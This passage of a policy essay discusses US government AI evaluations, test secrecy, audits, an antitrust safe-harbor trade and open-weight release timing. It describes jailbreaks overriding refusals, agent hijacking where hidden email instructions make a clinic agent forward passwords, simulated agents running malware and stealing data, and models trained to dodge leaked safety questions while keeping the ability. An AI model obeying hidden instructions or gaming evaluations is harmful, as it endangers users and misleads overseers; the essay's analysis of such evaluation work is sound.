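In its best-known published test, in September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The test used 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST's release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, concluded that DeepSeek trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption.

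In its security tests, CAISI gave the models overtly malicious requests, using a common jailbreaking technique to get around their refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

CAISI also tested *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, if a clinic's agent reads incoming email to book appointments, an attacker can email it an instruction to forward the clinic's passwords, which a poorly protected agent will obey. Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those running on American models, and in simulations they sent phishing messages, ran malware and stole data, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

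DeepSeek's 94% compliance rate probably had more to do with how DeepSeek trained its models than with the decision to publish them. All three DeepSeek models are open-weight, but so is gpt-oss, one of the four American models. If the 8% is a plain average for those four, gpt-oss complied with at most 32% of the malicious requests, even if the other three refused every one.

The comparison with gpt-oss also answers the objection that the method may credit a closed model for its host's filters, because a downloaded copy of gpt-oss has no filters unless its user adds them.

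The result is still of little use for judging the risk from determined criminals, who could train away gpt-oss's refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did. CAISI's figures are more useful to a clinic or software company that wants to run an open model without modifying it.

Other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. The administration's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of Chinese models, and CAISI described these models as "adversary AI", as South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the measurements, though it doesn't make them wrong. The hijacking ratio is also hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because 12% against 1% and 96% against 8% are both twelvefold differences, but a clinic would respond to them very differently.

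CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for comparable performance, but this matters less to users who run DeepSeek's weights on their own machines. CAISI also reported that use of DeepSeek had grown by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. That growth started from a low base, since DeepSeek released R1 that month.

### What to share, and with whom

An AI test becomes less useful as more people use it, unlike most things that governments provide for everyone, such as weather forecasts. Once the test's questions and answers are on the internet, developers may train models on them, sometimes by accident, and the models can then reproduce the answers without working them out.

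A model that can solve 40% of a test's problems without having seen them will score 58% if 30% of the problems have leaked and it has memorised those (30% + 0.7 × 40%). With a test for dangerous abilities, a leak can also lower the score, because a developer can train its model to refuse the leaked questions without removing the ability. Officials would then think the model safer than it is.

Secrecy prevents this, but it also keeps outsiders from looking for mistakes in the test. A developer whose model fails can't easily show that a question was faulty, and a competitor can't tell whether the questions favoured someone else's product.

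Tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking are also dangerous in themselves. A good biology test focuses on the steps that amateurs get wrong, and its answer key explains how to do them correctly. A simulated company network may contain working exploits. Even the scores can help a criminal decide which model to download, although defenders need them for much the same reason.

Testers can deal with part of the problem by sharing different things with different people:

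| What the tester has | Who could get it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software for running tests | Anyone | It contains no answers |
| Ordinary questions in current use | The testers, with developers bringing their models to them | Keeps the answers out of training data |
| Retired questions | Anyone | Outsiders can check old results |
| Weapons questions and working exploits | Vetted staff in secure facilities | The test could help an attacker |
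| Scores and a description of the method | Anyone, after urgent flaws are fixed | Users can compare models |

The UK's AI Security Institute published Inspect, its software for running tests, in May 2024. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to attempt them, and a scoring method. A university can write new tasks and use the existing software for the rest, and another laboratory can then run the same test. The institute can share the software and still keep its most sensitive tasks private.

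NIST is trying the second kind of sharing. It says one of its divisions is launching a *sequestered testbed*, a closed evaluation environment for outside researchers. A tester could also make secret questions easier to trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of them in advance, as Anthropic did with unpatched flaws, and releasing the questions when it retires them.

### Auditors and embedded evaluators

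Even a perfect test of a model would not have revealed that OpenAI's staff had let a dangerous experiment continue, so someone has to examine the company as well. An auditor visits periodically to check the company's conduct against a standard, while an *embedded evaluator* works inside the company for weeks or months and watches training and tests as they happen.

The June draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have two audits a year from licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). CAISI would certify these bodies. Cybersecurity Dive wrote that they would check whether a developer followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was adequate, then report to CAISI. Certifying the auditors and receiving their reports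 would be a large new job for CAISI, which has lost two directors in a year.

The FRONTIER Act took over the draft's safety rules in July, and Trahan's rewrite would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, is drafting his own testing and auditing bill.

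At the December conference, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia raised the conflict of interest in letting companies choose and pay their auditors. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client. Congress could reduce the conflict by having CAISI assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund financed by the firms.

Matt Schruers, the head of a technology industry association, objected that nobody had yet defined what an AI audit would measure. He has a point, because an accountant can check a company's books against accepted rules, while an AI auditor today would mostly check a company against its own promises. Shared tests would give auditors a firmer standard.

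The main advantage of embedding evaluators is timing. OpenAI's staff got an alert about the ExploitGym agents on 27 June, and the attack on Hugging Face began 14 days later. If audits happen every 182 days, there is about an 8% chance that one falls within those two weeks. An embedded evaluator with access to the alerts could have seen this one the same day, though OpenAI's own staff also saw it and let the test go on. An auditor might still have helped months earlier by noticing that OpenAI didn't monitor such tests properly.

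But an embedded evaluator depends on the company for workspace, system access and permission to stay. OpenAI set similar limits on the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Evaluators who work beside a company's engineers for months may also become reluctant to embarrass them. A legal right of access and a duty to report serious problems to CAISI would make evaluators harder to silence.

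Washington has considered other arrangements. In July, the administration was reportedly thinking about a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates the brokerage firms that fund it. The watchdog would have more money than CAISI if the AI industry funded it, but the firms would also have more influence over it. The same month, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

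### One test for everyone

Both strategies require shared tests. A government that relies on a few closed developers can use a common test to compare them without trusting each firm's own claims. In an open ecosystem, a small developer can use the same test before a release it can't undo, and a hospital can use the results to choose a model. British and American officials jointly tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out, showing that such testing is possible even for a foreign open model.

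But if everyone uses the same test, its flaws affect everyone's results. About a third of ExploitGym's targets may be impossible to break in the prescribed way, so a model that succeeded on every other target would score only about 67%. An official who took that score for moderate skill would underestimate every strong model. Developers would also learn which abilities the test measured and might neglect the dangers it left out.

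Government should therefore pay for at least two sets of tests, run by different people, and investigate when the results differ. The British institute already provides a second opinion for the United States, but it and CAISI can make the same mistake if they share questions as well as software. CAISI could spend part of any larger budget on outside teams who write their own tasks and try to prove its results wrong.

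## The safe-harbor proposal: combining the two strategies

Shared tests could also help decide which models American companies should publish. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a trade between the government and the leading AI developers. The government would give the developers the protection from antitrust law that they want, so that they can work together against threats such as the theft and distillation of their models. In return, the developers would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

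The protection would be a *safe harbor*, a rule that shields a company from liability as long as it meets certain conditions. The closed developers would keep their best models and get more freedom to defend them, while everyone else would get a regular supply of American models to download. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo*, a newsletter introducing the plan by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, criticizes past American open releases as "voluntary and one-off". This is a problem for users such as hospitals, which can't plan their software around a model that may never have a successor.

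Tests by two American companies are another reason the three want an alternative to Chinese models. In 2025 CrowdStrike found that mentioning Tibet or the Uyghurs made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. In 2026 Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told the user worked for the US government. CrowdStrike sells security software and Booz Allen is a government contractor, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the tests, preferably on American models too. The Manhattan Institute acknowledges there is no public evidence that the Chinese state planted a backdoor.

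### The terms of the trade

A developer could decline both the protection and the duty to publish, so the trade would produce open models only if developers valued the protection more than the sales they expected to lose. Nvidia and Meta would give up little, because they already publish models. OpenAI and Anthropic would give up more, because they sell access to their models and other companies could host a published model for less. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reported in July that DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18.

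The developers would publish "versions" of their models, which need not be the flagships. Anthropic, for example, would have to train a separate model rather than publish Fable 5. Fable has the same weights as Mythos 5, so anyone who downloaded it would get the hacking abilities that Anthropic reserves for approved users.

Congress would need to define "capable" firmly, or a developer could keep its protection by publishing a model that nobody wants to use. The obvious comparison is with the best foreign open-weight model on the release date. The licence also matters, because an American model could beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on every benchmark and still attract fewer businesses if its licence restricted what they could do with it. The Manhattan Institute reports that, among open releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese models but only 29% of American ones have a permissive Apache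 2.0 or MIT licence.

Developers normally want their models to pass safety tests, but a developer that would rather not publish might prefer to fail, and could easily do so by leaving hazardous material in the training data. If failing ended the duty to publish but not the protection, the developer would keep the protection without publishing. But if failing ended the protection at once, the developer would have a strong reason to pressure the evaluator. Congress could instead give the developer a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, to offer a weaker or better-filtered model, and suspend the protection only if it didn't.

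The evaluator might also run late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a different plan, in which CAISI would test models before release but developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff to finish on time, models could be released before testing was complete. For published weights, a missed deadline should block release, because a warning afterward would come too late, but the developer shouldn't lose its protection because of the government's delay. The paper also suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, because there are only about five frontier developers. That is plausible, but CAISI would need more than its current budget of $10 million.

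### How safety talks could become a cartel

A company can delay its own model for as long as it likes, but agreeing on the delay with a competitor may violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts automatically condemn some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms.

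Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. If the agreement had no other purpose, the court would be unlikely to uphold it, even if the safety argument for it were compelling.

If OpenAI notices a group of accounts collecting its model's answers for distillation, it can probably send Anthropic the technical details with little legal risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats if they left out matters such as prices, customers and business plans. OpenAI and Anthropic would face much more legal risk if they also agreed to postpone their next models until both had better defences.

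Such a delay might make everyone safer, but it would also save the companies money. Suppose that three developers each spend $2 billion on a new model every six months because none wants to fall behind. If they agree to train one model a year instead, each saves $2 billion a year, and their customers keep paying for old models that a competitor would otherwise have made cheaper. The developers would have reason to sign the same agreement whether they feared an accident or only wanted the money, so an official could not tell their motive from reading it.

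Cartels often collapse because members cheat in secret. Evaluators who checked every company's training runs would stop companies from cheating on a safety limit, but would also make a cartel easier to maintain. Safety standards can also keep out newcomers. *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a shared threshold gains influence over whether and when a competitor can release its model.

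Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* therefore advises companies to define any joint work narrowly, keep commercially sensitive information out of it, and continue making their own decisions. Congress could require all three as conditions of the safe harbor. It could also require that a government official attend every meeting and that smaller developers have the right to join on equal terms.

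### What the developers want, and what it is worth

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" so that developers in democratic countries could coordinate on safety standards and limits to development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed variations of the idea within hours. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Manhattan Institute describes a narrower request to Congress for protection to cooperate on security threats.

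Antitrust officials think existing law already allows the narrower kind of cooperation. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that the antitrust laws "don't prohibit that kind of work". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was more hostile, saying regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

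Companies' own lawyers are less confident. Just Security reports that they find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security, and that startups find the legal reviews especially burdensome. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination. The Justice Department is reportedly considering issuing some, but guidance governs only the agencies' own enforcement, and Mondaq notes that a private company could still sue. Lawfare has discussed legislative safe harbors, which could give stronger protection.

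A safe harbor for security talks would therefore be worth something to developers, but perhaps not enough to persuade them to publish good open models. Suppose, for illustration, that the extra legal certainty is worth $50 million a year to a developer, and publishing a good open model would cost it $300 million in sales. The developer would refuse. If the safe harbor also let it agree with its competitors to skip a $2 billion training run, it would accept. Developers would probably value the protection most if it covered such agreements, which would be the worst version for their customers. If Congress finds that too few developers accept a safe harbor limited to security talks, it should add money for open models before it considers protecting talks about the pace of development.

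### When to publish the weights

A developer would have to publish a model late enough for defenders to be ready but early enough that people still want it. The Manhattan Institute argues that some models can beat Chinese ones, be safe to publish and pose no threat to the developers' intellectual property, but concedes that the range of such models may be narrow.

Suppose a developer starts selling a closed model, defenders need three months to protect themselves against its abilities, and an equally capable foreign open-weight model appears after four months. If the developer publishes the weights after three months but before four, defenders are ready and the American open-weight model still comes first. If the foreign model appears after two months instead, the developer can't publish first without doing so before defenders are ready.

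| Situation | Defenders ready after | Foreign model appears after | Window for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 months | 4 months | Months 3 to 4 |
| Foreign developers catch up faster | 3 months | 2 months | None |
| The same, with faster patching | 1 month | 2 months | Months 1 to 2 |
| Slow repairs and a short gap | 5.5 months | 4 months | None |
| Slow repairs and a long gap | 5.5 months | 7 months | Months 5.5 to 7 |

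The last two rows use figures closer to real ones. In the earlier example about Mythos, finding one flaw, fixing it and installing the patch took five and a half months. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in hacking at four to seven months. On these figures, a window might or might not exist for a model with strong hacking abilities. The backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing makes a window less likely.

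A short window is also hard to combine with a predictable schedule. If a developer published weights on fixed dates every three months, a one-month window would include one of those dates only a third of the time. The developer would do better to promise each model's weights a set time after its launch, say fifteen weeks, unless the evaluator objected.

Developers could try to widen the window by giving defenders access before the launch. If defenders started two months early, they would be ready one month after the launch instead of three. But if the developer postponed the launch to allow this, a foreign competitor doing its own research would have the same two months to catch up. Early access helps more when the competitor depends on distilling the launched model, or when the developer needed the time for testing anyway.

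A smaller model can have a window of its own because it competes for different customers. In October 2026 Meta launched a closed frontier model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, reports that Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple Mac Studio desktops, far less hardware than Kimi K3 needs. A hospital could reasonably choose a weaker model that fits on its own machines. If that model had no dangerous abilities beyond those of models already available to download, the developer wouldn't need to wait for defenders.

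Filtering the training data could shorten the wait for a model that would otherwise be dangerous in biology, though it would help less when the danger is hacking.

Even without a window, a developer could publish once an equally capable foreign model was available, since its own release would add little danger. Its model might still attract a power company or defence contractor that could not use a Chinese one. Brookings expects people elsewhere to choose the best models regardless of origin, so a late release would probably win few other customers. Making this a general rule would also be risky, because the least careful developer in the world would determine when everyone else could publish. The evaluator would therefore also need an absolute limit.

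### Letting capability decide

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel propose tiers of openness based on a model's demonstrated safety, without offering antitrust protection in exchange. Developers would build the models, evaluators and standard-setters would define the thresholds, and governments would enforce them. If governments keep these roles separate, a developer that disagrees with an evaluator could ask for a second evaluation or challenge the government's decision in court.

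The threshold should change when the danger changes, even if the model does not. An evaluator that followed Tse and colleagues in weighing society's ability to cope might allow a stronger biology model after DNA suppliers began screening all orders. It might tighten the threshold for later models if someone found an easy way to undo data filtering.

Thinking Machines Lab, run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, already uses a version of this approach. It moves from monitored access towards open weights as the evidence allows, according to SmarterX. Before publishing its Inkling models, the company ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and fine-tuned the models to find their worst-case abilities. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company made the final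 decision itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Tech Policy Press argues that developers should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish their models' weights. A tiered system could apply the same tests to open and closed models but set stricter limits for open ones.

### Trusted access with smaller open models

Meta, Google and OpenAI already combine closed flagship models with weaker open ones, and OpenAI gives approved defenders access to abilities it blocks for the public. None of this requires a new law. But each company decides whom to trust and what to publish, and it can stop publishing at any time. A security researcher whom OpenAI or Anthropic turns away can use an open model instead, but it probably won't have the abilities she applied for.

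*Position* (2025) argues that part of this arrangement should be compulsory. Leading developers would have to publish small "analog" versions of their frontier models after a set delay, each capped at a small fraction of the original's size. Researchers could study the small model and apply what they learned to the large one. The analog might be good enough for dictation at a medical clinic, but the size limit could leave it too weak for a hospital's harder tasks. Congress or a regulator would have to set the limit and the delay, and developers could seek a longer delay for a model with dangerous abilities.

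### Weights for approved hosts only

A developer could also give its weights to a group of approved hosting companies without publishing them. Customers could then compare hosts on price and privacy, and the hosts could monitor use and install fixes. Gomes makes a similar suggestion, that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more users where somebody can audit them. He also discusses sealed hardware that protects weights while the model runs.

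Each additional host gives thieves another place to steal the weights from. If each host has an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft across ten hosts is almost 10%. Limiting access can also fail. Interconnects AI notes that a group on the chat service Discord got unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos while it was still in its most limited private test.

Approved hosts would also do little for people who need independence from Washington. An order like the one against Fable 5 could apply to every American host on the same evening. Hosts in allied countries might offer more protection if the licence let them keep running the model. But according to research Gomes cites, only 39 countries have public cloud centres, and only 30 of those offer the necessary chips. A clinic would still have to send its dictation to another company's machines, unless a local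 hospital qualified as a host.

The table compares the four designs. Where the law does not yet exist, the entries show the most likely or sensible arrangement.

| | Safe harbor | Capability tiers | Trusted access and smaller open models | Approved hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | An independent evaluator, under rules from Congress | Evaluators and standard-setters | The developer | The developer or a licensing body |
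| Where to appeal | A court | A second evaluator, then a court | Usually only the developer | The licensing body, if there is one |
| What triggers a change | A new foreign model, or slow progress by defenders | New abilities, attacks or public defences | Misuse, or a stronger open model elsewhere | Theft or misuse at a host |
| Lock-in | Lower, except at the frontier | Lower for models that pass | Lower for ordinary tasks | Easier to change host, but not developer |
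| Concentrated failure | Open models provide a backup | Open models provide a backup | Open models provide a weaker backup | One order could stop every host |
| Irreversible release | Tests reduce the risk, but a schedule adds pressure | Lowest if the limits are strict | Limited by the weaker models | Only through theft |
| Fragmentation | Many versions | Many versions | Many versions of the small model | Few versions, which hosts can repair |

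Some of these designs would work better together. For example, a model too dangerous to publish but useful to hospitals could go to approved hosts as a middle tier, and the evaluator could consider full release once defenders were able to counter its dangers.

### Objections from both sides

Some people reject any plan that ends with the publication of powerful models. Under one heading, the newsletter *AI #179 Part 2* says that open-weight frontier models "Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". It argues that no law can both let people publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks. That is correct, but the safe harbor would require a model to pass a test first. A better objection is that a company with a release due in two weeks will press the evaluator for a favourable answer. Letting the company substitute an older or smaller model would relieve much of that pressure.

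Frank replies to safety objections with the usual argument that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does. That argument justifies publishing an American model with similar abilities, but not the first model that can break into a well-defended network.

Opponents of concentrated power object to the other half of the trade, the antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for it a ruse. Townhall's pro-market *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) predicts that a coordinated slowdown would freeze competition and protect a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. These objections are strong against an exemption for talks about pace, but much weaker against letting companies warn each other about stolen passwords or fraudulent accounts, since customers gain nothing when two companies suffer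 the same attack.

In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute said that the developers sincerely held many of their views on safety, but that cheaper competitors also made their companies vulnerable. An independent evaluator would help with this conflict of interest, because the developers would not decide which competing models were too dangerous.

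In *An open letter to Dario*, Jake Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, proposes a much tougher bargain, in which companies would have to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. He expects this to slow development, and it probably would, since fewer investors would pay for a training run whose result competitors could download on the first day. But the rule would have forced Anthropic either to release Fable's weights, hacking abilities included, or to keep the model from ordinary customers. Both would have been worse than selling it with safeguards.

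The labs also object that they would get protection to fight distillation, but then have to publish models that anyone could distil without an account or a usage limit. This would do little damage if the published models were well behind the flagships, but such models would also be less likely to beat Chinese ones. The labs' wish to protect their methods therefore narrows the release window further.

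Congress could avoid this conflict by separating the two halves of the trade. The Justice Department could publish guidance on security talks without asking for anything in return. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The government could do this by funding them directly, through a public contract that specifies the licence, the tests and the date of the next version. Taxpayers would pay for the models, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not have to publish models against their commercial interests, and nobody would have to relax antitrust law to persuade them.
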